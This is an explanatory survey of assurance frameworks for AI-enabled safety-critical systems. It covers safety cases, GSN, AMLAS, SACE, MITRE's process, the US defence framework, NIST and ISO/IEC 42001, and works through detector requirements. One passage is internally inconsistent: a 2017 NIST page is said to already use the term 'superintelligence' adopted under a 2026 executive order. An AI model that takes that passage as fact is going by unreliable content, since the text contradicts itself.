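# Assurance frameworks for validating AI-enabled systems in safety-critical domains

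## What it means to assure an AI-enabled system

An AI-enabled system is a whole product or service, including its hardware, ordinary software and users, in which at least one part is AI. In most safety work, that part is a machine learning (ML) component, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Assurance means grounds for sufficient confidence that the system will do what its developers intend without unacceptable risk. Most of the people who need those grounds buy, license or depend on the system but did not build it.

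The word "unacceptable" is there because nobody can show that a system is free of risk. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which sets out an approach for the US Department of Defense. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also want a numerical limit, with good reasons to believe that a harmful behaviour will occur, for example, no more than once in a million demands.

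One example is an automated insulin delivery system described in the draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches. A model predicts blood glucose from sensor readings and the meals and exercise that the user has entered. Another function of the device uses the prediction to decide how much insulin to deliver. The model is the ML component of a system that also includes the sensor, the dosing software, the pump and the wearer.

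### From harm to safety case

Suppose the model predicts a glucose level far above the true one. The device delivers too much insulin, and the user's blood glucose falls until they lose consciousness. Kapusta and colleagues define terms for this, some adapted from the US military's system safety standard. The injury is the harm, an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or a mission. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm, which in this case is a large overestimate reaching the dosing function. The overdose is a mishap. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability, so a cap on each dose reduces risk by limiting severity, and a more accurate model reduces it by making overdoses rarer.

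A prediction error would be far less dangerous in an app that only draws a chart than in a safety-critical system. Hazards arise from systems in use, so a model's error rate alone cannot establish whether the model is safe. Authors also define "hazard" slightly differently. Bloomfield and Rushby reserve the word for circumstances whose risk of harm is unacceptably high, which gives a shorter list than the military definition does, so anyone comparing two hazard lists should check which definition the analysts used.

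An assurance claim is a statement in which stakeholders must have sufficient confidence, such as "the device will not deliver a dangerous overdose more often than the agreed rate". Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. A test report is evidence, but it does not settle everything, including whether the testers used the sensor that patients will wear or included people who exercise hard. An argument closes these gaps with intermediate claims, each supported by further claims or by evidence, that together support the top-level claim.

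An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an assurance claim is true. When the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context, engineers call it a safety case. The argument applies only in that context, so a safety case for adults using a pump at home does not support giving the pump to children.

Safety cases are much older than machine learning. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note that safety cases have been used in nuclear power, rail, defence and aerospace, and that standards and regulations now require them. Engineers turned to safety cases again when software spread quickly through safety-related equipment, because there was little settled practice to comply with and developers had to explain why what they had done was enough. Paterson and colleagues argue that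 machine learning is now in the same position, and their method, AMLAS, produces a safety case for an ML component.

AI assurance may inherit some of its principles from before software assurance. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) divides the field into human and organisational assurance (roughly 1980 to 2000), software assurance (2000 to 2020) and AI assurance since then, and reports that some principles from the first period apply more directly to AI than they did to software. The support for this mapping is a workshop in which practitioners judged whether it looked right, which is a fairly weak test. The mapping is still plausible, because overseeing a component that nobody can read is somewhat like overseeing a person.

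### Why requirement-to-code tracing breaks down

Conventional assurance of critical software follows a chain. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and arrive at requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. Specifications then state how the system will do it, and programmers implement the specifications. Once the engineers have validated the requirements, three verification tasks remain:

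- Intent: the specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specifications.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that does not come from the requirements, such as the unused part of a software library, has no unacceptable impact.

The ordinary dosing code in the pump suits this method well. One requirement might be that the pump never exceeds a maximum hourly dose. A reviewer can point to the lines that enforce the limit and to the test designed to make the pump exceed it. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires two-way links between requirements at every level, source code and test data, as *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains. Reviewers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that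 nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the aim as justifying each line of embedded code by a requirement.

Testing the finished product is not enough to assure the most critical systems, because it would take too long. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another *n* failure-free hours at about even. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate no worse than about one in a billion hours. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. If knowledge of the design gives engineers strong prior confidence that the system contains few or no faults, *n* failure-free hours can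 support a prediction of about 10*n* more. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, direct testing might be feasible, though the testers must still sample real use accurately. Tracing therefore matters most where the tolerable failure rate is lowest.

The chain breaks with the glucose model because its behaviour depends on a large set of numerical parameters that a training algorithm adjusted, and no parameter corresponds to a requirement. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), developers can trace a requirement to training data, learning settings and test cases, but usually not to the elements of the model that meet it. They can show that particular examples come out right, but not that every case under the requirement will. The paper suggests more tests for each requirement, and requirements that state more clearly which cases the component can and cannot handle.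 Stating these limits can restrict where people may use the product.

Tracing also needs a specification to start from, and often no complete one exists. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examined ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and found that it assumes complete safety requirements for each component. The paper then asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Developers use machine learning for such tasks largely because they cannot write that specification. A training set is a poor substitute. The rule "stop insulin whenever glucose is below this level" covers every possible reading, whereas a million past readings cover only those cases, and the developers must hope that the model extends them sensibly to a patient unlike any in the data. Good results on the training set prove little, since the model was fitted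 to that set.

Others have tried to make data a larger part of the specification. Paterson and colleagues treat datasets as an encoding of what the component should do, and they require an argument that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system for recognising airport runway signs in which datasets represent the high-level software requirements. The project built a tool to link dataset elements to written data requirements, and reviewers checked a sample of the links. This recovers part of the chain, because a reviewer can find out whether the developers collected images of each required kind, but it does not trace what the network learned from those images.

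*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report, CoDANN II, on the underlying difficulty: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper then attributes this to non-deterministic output, which overstates the matter, because a trained network with fixed parameters will usually return the same output for the same input. But nobody can work out from the requirement what that output will be. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says more cautiously that behaviour learned from data may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from system to component.

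How much this matters depends on the stakes. DO-178C does not apply its objectives for low-level requirements to Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* uses this exemption to fit an ML model into the existing standard at that level. For more critical uses, Bloomfield and Rushby would place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler, conventionally assured guards, such as the pump's dose limit. AMLAS is a method for establishing justified confidence in the learned part itself. The two approaches can be combined, and a self-driving car probably needs both, because a guard that must recognise other vehicles is likely to need machine learning too.

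### Three meanings of "validation"

In engineering, verification checks that something meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that the requirements, or the finished system, serve the real need in the real setting. Suppose a drug pump's specification allows a certain prediction error, and tests show that the pump's model stays within it. The model passes verification, but if an error of that size can still cause an overdose during sleep, it fails validation, and more testing against the same specification won't reveal the problem.

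Machine-learning developers use "validation" to mean a step in building a model. They commonly divide their data into a training set, a "validation set" for adjusting settings and choosing between candidate models, and a test set for the final check. Because the validation set is used to choose the model, the chosen model's score on it tends to overstate its performance. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks manufacturers not to call training or tuning "validation" in their submissions, and reserves the word for objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. "Validated on 5,000 patients" in a supplier's brochure could therefore refer to an independent check or to data that the developers used to choose the model. "Verification data" is a safer name for data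 kept apart from the developers and used to check the finished model.

IMDRF defines clinical validation as measuring whether software yields a clinically meaningful output for its target use in the health situation the manufacturer intends. It also separates external validation of a model, which tests whether performance carries over to data from outside development, from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device with its users and workflow. A glucose model could perform well on data from five new hospitals even if people learn to ignore the alarms on the pump that uses it. For software that looks for cancer in scans, the evaluation may focus on whether the output is accurate and clinically useful. For the insulin system, evaluators may need to establish whether patients' outcomes improved.

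### Writing an argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Long safety arguments are hard to follow in prose, and weak steps are easy to miss. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents these arguments as diagrams. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club now publishes its definition as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. Context fixes the scope of a claim. An assumption is a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. A fragment for the insulin system might contain the following.

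| Element | Text | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Overestimates by the glucose model do not create an unacceptable risk of overdose | Top |
| Context C1 | Adults with type 1 diabetes, at home, using the sensor named in the instructions | Attached to G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argue over each cause of overestimates in the hazard analysis | Below G1 |
| Assumption A1 | The hazard analysis includes every credible cause | Attached to S1 |
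| Goal G2 | A sensor that reads falsely high does not lead to an overdose | Below S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Report on the simulated sensor-fault tests | Below G2 |
| Goal G3 | A meal that the user enters but does not eat does not lead to an overdose | Below S1 |

Lines with solid arrowheads run down from each goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads connect it to its context and assumptions. G3 has no evidence yet, so the author would mark it with a hollow diamond to show that it is undeveloped. In this notation, no goal may support itself, even indirectly. A justification records why the author considers a claim or strategy acceptable.

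A reviewer would probably start with A1. Exercise that the user never enters can push glucose below the predicted level, and if the hazard analysis missed this, G1 loses its support however good the sensor tests were. SCSC states that using GSN does not make an argument true. The diagram shows people which points they can dispute. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also covers claim trees, which serve much the same purpose with fewer symbols.

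Authors can also reuse the structure of an argument. An argument pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks, usually marked by curly brackets, to fill in for a particular system. One AMLAS pattern begins with the goal that "{ML component}" satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

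### What frameworks, standards and laws can require

An assurance framework, such as AMLAS or the US defence framework, is a set of steps, claims and evidence requirements for establishing and keeping assurance. Nobody has to follow a framework until a customer writes it into a contract, or an official with the power to refuse a system asks for the documents it describes.

A technical standard sets requirements for a product or for how engineers develop it, as DO-178C does for airborne software. ISO, the international standards organisation, describes standards as voluntary, and a company usually becomes obliged to follow one by agreeing to a contract or by declaring to a regulator that it conforms. The FDA accepts such declarations for standards it recognises and recommends sending supporting documents with them. ED-324, the main technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, has not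 yet been published. The *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

A management-system standard applies to the organisation. ISO 13485, the main one for medical devices, covers the policies, processes and procedures a manufacturer uses to keep quality consistent. An auditor could confirm that the pump's maker has a procedure for approving new model versions and that its staff follow it, but this would not show that the latest version predicts glucose well enough.

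A law binds manufacturers whether or not they agree to it, and it can make a voluntary standard compulsory. For example, in February 2024 the FDA issued a rule, effective 2 February 2026, that incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 into US medical device regulation by reference.

In FDA's guidance documents, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a legal requirement, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. The guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has even less authority because FDA's web page still describes it as a draft. A manufacturer can depart from it without breaking a rule, but must still convince FDA in another way that the pump is safe and effective.

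## Choosing a general framework

The main general frameworks differ most in what they assure. AMLAS covers a single ML component. SACE, also from the University of York, covers a whole autonomous system, one that can make decisions without direct human control. MITRE's process and the US defence framework cover AI-enabled systems of any kind, including ones that only advise people. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation manages AI.

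A developer will often need more than one framework, because a good argument about a glucose model does not establish that the insulin pump using it is safe, and a well-run company can still release a bad model.

### AMLAS, for a learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance work into six stages. Teams carry out the stages alongside ordinary model development, and each stage uses documents or data from earlier ones. Version 1 dates from February 2021, and York has since issued Version 1.1.

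| Stage | What the team starts with | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component, in terms that would suit any technology |
| 2. ML requirements assurance | The component's safety requirements; the system and environment descriptions | ML safety requirements, which set measurable limits on performance and robustness |
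| 3. Data management assurance | ML safety requirements | Development data and internal test data for stage 4; verification data for stage 5 |
| 4. Model learning assurance | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The chosen model, a log of development decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Model verification assurance | The model, the verification data and the ML safety requirements | Verification results and a justification of the verification data |
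| 6. Model deployment assurance | The model; the system and environment descriptions; the specification of the hardware and software it will run on | Integration test results, a log of deployment assumptions and the last part of the safety case |

Robustness here means that the model still performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The verification data goes straight from stage 3 to stage 5, so the development team cannot adjust the model to suit it. The team may also have to return to earlier stages because of the results. For example, if the model fails in fog at stage 5, the team may have to revise the robustness requirements from stage 2 and collect more foggy images.

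At the end of each AMLAS stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns link to form the safety case. The first pattern contains the assumption that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the component. AMLAS has no stage for checking this, so Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE or ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that can arise when nothing has broken.

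York designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models. Other teams have applied the method beyond such models, including to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn rewards. Published cases also cover emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These cases show that teams can complete the method, but not that it makes components safer, and Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability".

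### SACE, for a whole autonomous system

The current edition of SACE is Version 1.1, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* on 27 July 2026. Most of the changes since the 2022 edition are in stage 8, where the authors renamed documents and revised the argument pattern for verification. A team with a safety case based on the old edition should check that part first. The eight stages are:

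1. **Operating context:** define what the system does autonomously, where it does it and which scenarios it will meet.
2. **Hazardous scenarios:** find the situations in which its interactions and decisions could cause harm.
3. **Safe operating concept:** specify how the system must behave to keep those hazards under control.
4. **Safety requirements:** turn the concept into requirements at each level of the design.
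5. **Design:** justify the design decisions at each level.
6. **Hazardous failures:** find and manage the failures that those decisions could introduce.
7. **Out-of-context operation:** show that the system remains safe when it leaves its operating context, whether a person takes over or it strays out by accident.
8. **Verification:** gather evidence that the system and its subsystems meet their safety requirements.

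The level of detail in stage 1 can determine what the team finds in later stages. One of the guidance's examples is a delivery robot in an office. Some sensors cannot detect translucent walls or doors, so the team has to record the material as well as listing "walls" and "doors".

SACE's top-level claim is that the system "is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". However, all of SACE's activities take place before deployment, so the developer must get procedures for safe operation from elsewhere. The developer also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe" before starting. Hawkins and colleagues don't give one because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from one a person controls, and because the definition depends on ethics, law and the industry. SACE also doesn't cover groups of systems that work together.

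SACE runs alongside an existing system safety process and stops at the requirements for subsystems. AMLAS then covers any component that uses machine learning. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, Hawkins explains that the safety case from AMLAS fits inside the one from SACE.

### MITRE's process and assurance plan

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, published its process in June 2024. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, define AI assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. They include minor risks that would only make the system less useful, which a safety case might ignore. The process has four steps:

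1. **Discover assurance needs.** The team studies the problem, the intended use, foreseeable misuse and known trouble with similar systems.
2. **Characterise and prioritise risks.** It estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, mostly by judgement, and ranks the risks according to what the system is for.
3. **Evaluate risks.** Testers examine the components separately, then together, with users and in realistic settings.
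4. **Manage risks.** The team reduces, avoids, shares or transfers each risk, and then reassesses what is left.

The team repeats the steps until it reaches the level of assurance it needs. It records the results in an assurance plan with 13 components, which people keep updating while the system is in use.

| Component | Content | Step |
|---|---|---|
| PM1 | The assurance process as tailored to this system, with a list of activities | 1 |
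| PM2 | Resources and timelines for each activity, including review and approval | 1 |
| PM3 | Who carries out each activity and who approves the outcome | 1 |
| PM4 | The organisation's AI policies and how they affect the process | 1 |
| SC1 | The problem, the proposed system, its scope and its expected uses and effects | 1 |
| SC2 | The needs and requirements to assure, in testable form, with reasons | 1 |
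| SC3 | The risk assessment | 2 and 3, with updates in 4 |
| LA1 | How people record, maintain and share assurance information | 4 |
| LA2 | How they keep the correct versions and settings in use | 4 |
| LA3 | How they make changes, and which changes restart the process | 4 |
| LA4 | How they receive, track and resolve reported problems | 4 |
| LA5 | Who monitors the system in use, and how | 4 |
| LA6 | Tests for checking the requirements and the size of the risks | 4 |

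The letters stand for process management, system characterisation and life cycle assurance. A team that followed this order would write its test protocol, LA6, after running the tests in step 3. It makes more sense to draft LA6 before testing and revise it in step 4.

MITRE does not require an argument linking the evidence to claims. A reader can look up a risk and the related tests in the plan, but may have to work out why those tests are enough.

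### The hospital robot pilot

MITRE tried the process in several quick pilot studies, including ones on a policy search tool, a biometric system and an augmented-reality microscope. Robbins and colleagues describe one study in detail, in which the team was building a prototype robot that takes an order from a clinician, drives to the right patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

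The team wrote the process management part of the plan first, then described the system while building it. The team found some needs that would not appear in an ordinary safety analysis. For example, patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so wasting their time counted as a problem.

Two hazards stood out in the first risk assessment. The robot might misidentify the patient, which could put the readings in the wrong record and lead to the wrong treatment. It might also get lost, which would usually delay care or waste time. Getting lost was less dangerous, but the team expected it to happen often.

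Tests supported these judgements, and the team redesigned the software so that the robot would mistake one patient for another only if several unlikely, independent failures all occurred. To deal with the robot getting lost, the team added a separate positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its position.

The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks relevant to the completed system. The new parts could also fail, so the team had planned for such failures to end without harm. It tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, then the robot itself, including with human participants. Robbins and colleagues conclude that the risks were adequately controlled, but they also identify components that needed improvement. They give no failure rates, so readers cannot compare the result with a numerical limit.

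The pilot team outlined solutions for the life cycle part of the plan, LA1 to LA6, but did not put them into practice. For example, its change management plan called for a review, automatic tests and possibly further evaluation before anyone changed the system. The pilot therefore provides some evidence that the process helps a team find and reduce risks during development, but none about how well the plan works once the robot is in operation and a hospital depends on it.

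### The US defence framework

MITRE's process and the US defence framework of April 2025 both use an assurance plan, and Ariel Kapusta worked on both. The defence framework also requires explicit assurance claims and an assurance case to support them. Kapusta and colleagues present this framework as a proposal and say programmes will need more detailed instructions before they can apply it.

One reason to use a single assurance case is that defence programmes usually review safety, cybersecurity, performance and ethics separately. Security testers might look for ordinary software flaws in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both groups could fail to check whether someone can make the robot move dangerously by placing a specially designed pattern in front of its camera.

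The top-level claim is that "the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The claim applies over the system's whole life, provided the system stays within its defined scope.

The framework sets no minimum performance or maximum risk. Kapusta and colleagues intend it for everything from logistics analysis to autonomous vehicles, so no single limit would suit every system. They also want programmes to keep using their existing safety and security standards. Developers must therefore set the criteria for each system and decide how stakeholders will express their confidence in it. The drawback is that two programmes can complete every step and still accept very different risks, so anyone judging a finished case needs to check what the criteria are and who chose them.

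#### Prepare for assurance

The first phase has eight steps, and the team may return to them as the design changes:

1. Start the assurance plan, with initial objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the need that the system is supposed to meet.
3. Document the system, including its requirements, architecture, expected use and foreseeable misuse.
4. Identify what is specific to AI, such as the models, the data, the ways people interact with them and the policies that apply.
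5. Break the top-level claim into smaller claims.
6. Decide what evidence the claims need, and how reviewers will examine and accept the assurance cases.
7. Complete the plan by assigning activities, responsibilities and dates.
8. Write the protocols for maintaining assurance after deployment.

The sixth step best protects against choosing standards to fit the results. A team that decides what counts as enough evidence only after testing will be tempted to settle for what it has.

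#### Establish assurance

The second phase is a loop of seven steps. The team plans an assessment, carries it out and analyses the results. It then makes improvements and checks that it made them correctly and that they solved the problem. Reviewers examine the assurance case, and then stakeholders decide whether to accept it. An assessment can be a test, a survey, an audit or a simulation, and early ones may only look for hazards.

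A system leaves this phase only when stakeholders accept the top-level case. Kapusta and colleagues define an "assured" system as one whose stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the claim and have accepted the case. A system with a persuasive but mistaken case could meet that definition, so reviewers need the knowledge and independence to reject such a case.

#### Maintain assurance

The third phase has ten activities in no fixed order. Some run continuously, some at intervals, and others only after a particular event:

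- monitor the system in operation;
- collect other information, such as operators' comments and new regulations;
- review all this information for new risks;
- control modifications, settings and versions, including retrained models;
- keep stakeholders informed;
- reassess the system regularly and after major changes;
- deal with emerging risks;
- respond to incidents and find their causes;
- keep the plans and protocols up to date;
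- carry out anything else in the assurance plan, such as operator training.

If one of these activities turns up a serious problem, the team may have to go back to an earlier phase.

### Frameworks for the organisation

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any industry. Its four functions are "govern" (policies, responsibilities and culture), "map" (a system's context and risks), "measure" (analysing and tracking those risks) and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories under these functions. The framework can help a company notice that nobody is responsible for monitoring a model, but it does not set out how to argue that the model is safe.

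Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still current, though NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST's April 2026 concept note for a version tailored to critical infrastructure is of more interest to safety engineers.

The revised documents may be hard to find under their old names. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September 2026 executive order directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), already uses the new term, so it is worth searching for both terms.

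ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires them to set an AI policy, assess risks, consider how their systems could affect people and society, carry out internal audits and keep improving. They must also justify which of the controls listed in an annex they adopt and which they leave out. Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation seek a certificate from an outside auditor.

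### Comparing the frameworks

The table assumes that a team has already decided, or agreed with a customer, to follow the framework.

| Framework | What is assured | Is a written argument compulsory? | Who accepts the result | What is left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS (2021) | ML component | Yes | Whoever decides on deploying the system | System hazard analysis, measures and numerical limits |
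| SACE, Version 1.1 (2026) | Autonomous system | Yes, though its exact structure can vary | Whoever decides on deploying the system | Definition of "sufficiently safe", and safety in operation |
| MITRE process (2024) | AI-enabled system | No, but an assurance plan is | Depends on the use, for example a buyer or regulator | Risk limits, test methods and any argument |
| US defence framework (2025) | AI-enabled system | Yes | Stakeholders chosen under the assurance plan | Criteria, methods and roles |
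| NIST framework, Version 1.0 (2023) | Organisation's management of AI risk | No | The organisation itself | Risk tolerance and choice of actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisation's management system | No | An outside auditor, if it seeks a certificate | Performance targets and choice of controls |

MITRE gives the most detail about who does what. In Robbins and colleagues' illustrative scheme, a programme office buys the system, oversees its deployment and makes sure it meets the assurance requirements. Regulators decide whether a regulated system may operate, and separate monitors watch it afterwards. The person or body ultimately accountable can change during this process. A team using AMLAS or SACE could borrow this scheme, since York's methods describe the safety case in far more detail than the decision to accept it.

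None of the six specifies an acceptable failure rate. A developer who needs one will have to get it from a regulator, a customer, an industry standard or an analysis of the harm a failure could cause.

### Combining them

It is usually best to begin with the whole system, because the safety requirements for each learned component come from there. For an autonomous product, a team can use SACE for the system and AMLAS for each learned component. SACE fits less well when people make the decisions, as with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist. In that case, the team could use its industry's usual hazard analysis and use the resulting requirements as the input to AMLAS.

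Other hazard analyses can also replace SACE. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) describes a naval project that follows AMLAS and finds hazards with STPA and SOTIF. The project uses STPA, which examines how the parts of a system control one another, for malfunctions, and SOTIF, the approach in ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when people deploy the system in an unsuitable environment.

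SACE's activities end before deployment, so the team also needs a plan for operation. Either the defence framework's ten maintenance activities or LA1 to LA6 from MITRE's plan would cover this stage. For a robot like the one in MITRE's pilot, a team might build the system safety case with SACE, use AMLAS for the model that recognises patients, and write LA1 to LA6 for the hospital staff who will run the robot.

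A US defence programme could put all of this inside the defence framework. The safety case from SACE and AMLAS would support the claims about safety, and other evidence would support the claims about effectiveness and security. Kapusta and colleagues allow teams to refer to existing documents, so teams should not have to rewrite their hazard analysis.

A smaller project can start with only the first step of MITRE's process. In MITRE's pilots, the report from that step was useful on its own, and a team can produce one before it has a working prototype. A company that cannot easily change its development process might prefer SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), which does not depend on any particular life cycle or argument structure. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 become more useful when an organisation has several AI systems and wants to manage them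 consistently. Industry documents, such as BS 30440 for healthcare products, supplement whichever general framework the team chooses.

When a team combines frameworks, the biggest practical danger is that it ends up describing a different system under each one. SACE has an "operational domain model", AMLAS an "environment description", the defence framework a "defined scope" and MITRE a "scope of use" in SC1. The team should keep one description of the operating context and refer to it everywhere. If the hospital later wants to send its robot to a children's ward, the team can update that description and recheck every claim that relied on the old one, including claims about unchanged models.

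## Turning hazards into claims and requirements

AMLAS begins once engineers have analysed the hazards of the whole system. In its first two stages, the team turns the results of that analysis into requirements that the developers of one ML component can test. A mistake in either stage can go undetected in all later testing, because testers check the model against the requirements they are given.

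### What stage 1 needs

In stage 1 of Hawkins and colleagues' process, the team defines the component's safety requirements from four inputs. An omission in any of these inputs can make the requirements wrong.

| Input | What it contains | What can go wrong if it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| System safety requirements | How the component's failures could contribute to each hazard, and how much risk is acceptable | Nobody limits a failure that the hazard analysis missed, or developers have no basis for a numerical limit |
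| Environment description | The places, conditions and working practices around the system | A cancer-screening tool goes to a clinic where no independent clinician checks its output |
| System description | The architecture, including sensors, other components and the links between them | Engineers count on a backup that does not exist |
| Component description | The component's role, inputs and outputs | The model receives images from a type of X-ray machine that it cannot handle |

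The acceptable level of risk can come from an existing system, a standard, or experts and users who know the setting. Human supervision can also lower the requirements on the component, but only if the supervisors notice its mistakes, which they may fail to do if they trust the machine too much.

Requirements from stage 1 do not mention machine learning, and would apply equally to a component that a programmer had written by hand.

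### Three requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues' main worked example is a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. A camera sends video frames to an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. The car combines these detections over time in a database of nearby objects, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes and steering.

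If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that is not there, the car may stop suddenly and a vehicle behind may hit it. A real sign in the wrong place can be just as dangerous, for example if the car stops on a motorway because of a sign meant for drivers leaving it. Paterson and colleagues set one requirement for each problem:

- **SR1, missed signs:** the detector must find any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
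- **SR2, false signs:** the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3, position:** the detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

To derive SR1, engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet. For example, if one miss in 100,000 miles is acceptable and the car meets 200 signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 20,000. The frame rate and the decision component's rules determine how many frames must contain a detection for the car to respond. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and how well it brakes in bad conditions.

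Paterson and colleagues describe these steps but do not give the figures that lead to 95%, so a reviewer could not check the result. The earlier paper *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) shows why such figures matter. It requires a car to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, assuming that the car travels at 60 km/h and slows by about 20 km/h every second when braking comfortably. But a car slowing steadily at that rate would stop in 25 metres. The longer distance is conservative and may include a margin, though the paper does not mention one.

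### Why consecutive frames matter

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the full calculation for a similar problem. An aircraft system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign, and the safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in no more than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector checks 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of failing to confirm it is about 0.5 in 10,000. Pai therefore sets the maximum miss rate per image at 10%.

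As Pai acknowledges, the misses are not independent, because successive images show the same sign from almost the same place. In the extreme case, a detector could miss one sign in ten completely and find all the others in every image. It would meet the 10% limit while missing 500 times as many signs as the safety assessment allows. Pai assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the system with realistic, correlated data. They therefore need to test the system on complete approaches to signs as well as on individual images.

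SR1 has the same weakness if testers pool all their frames. A detector could reach 95% overall while missing one sign in twenty in every frame. The words "any stop sign" suggest that the detector must reach 95% for each sign, but the team should state this explicitly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a more precise requirement for a pedestrian braking system tested in simulation. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at 10 images a second, the detector must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

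False signs raise a similar problem. At an assumed 10 frames a second, the stop-sign detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. A false rate of 1% allows 360 false frames an hour, so the car can't brake for each of them.

Suppose the car brakes only after the detector reports a sign in three frames in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of three false frames together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The car would then brake falsely about once every 28 hours of driving.

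Now suppose that each false frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false frames would then form about 180 runs, a quarter of which would last at least three frames. The car would brake for a false sign 45 times an hour, over 1,000 times as often as before, even though the detector's error rate per frame has not changed.

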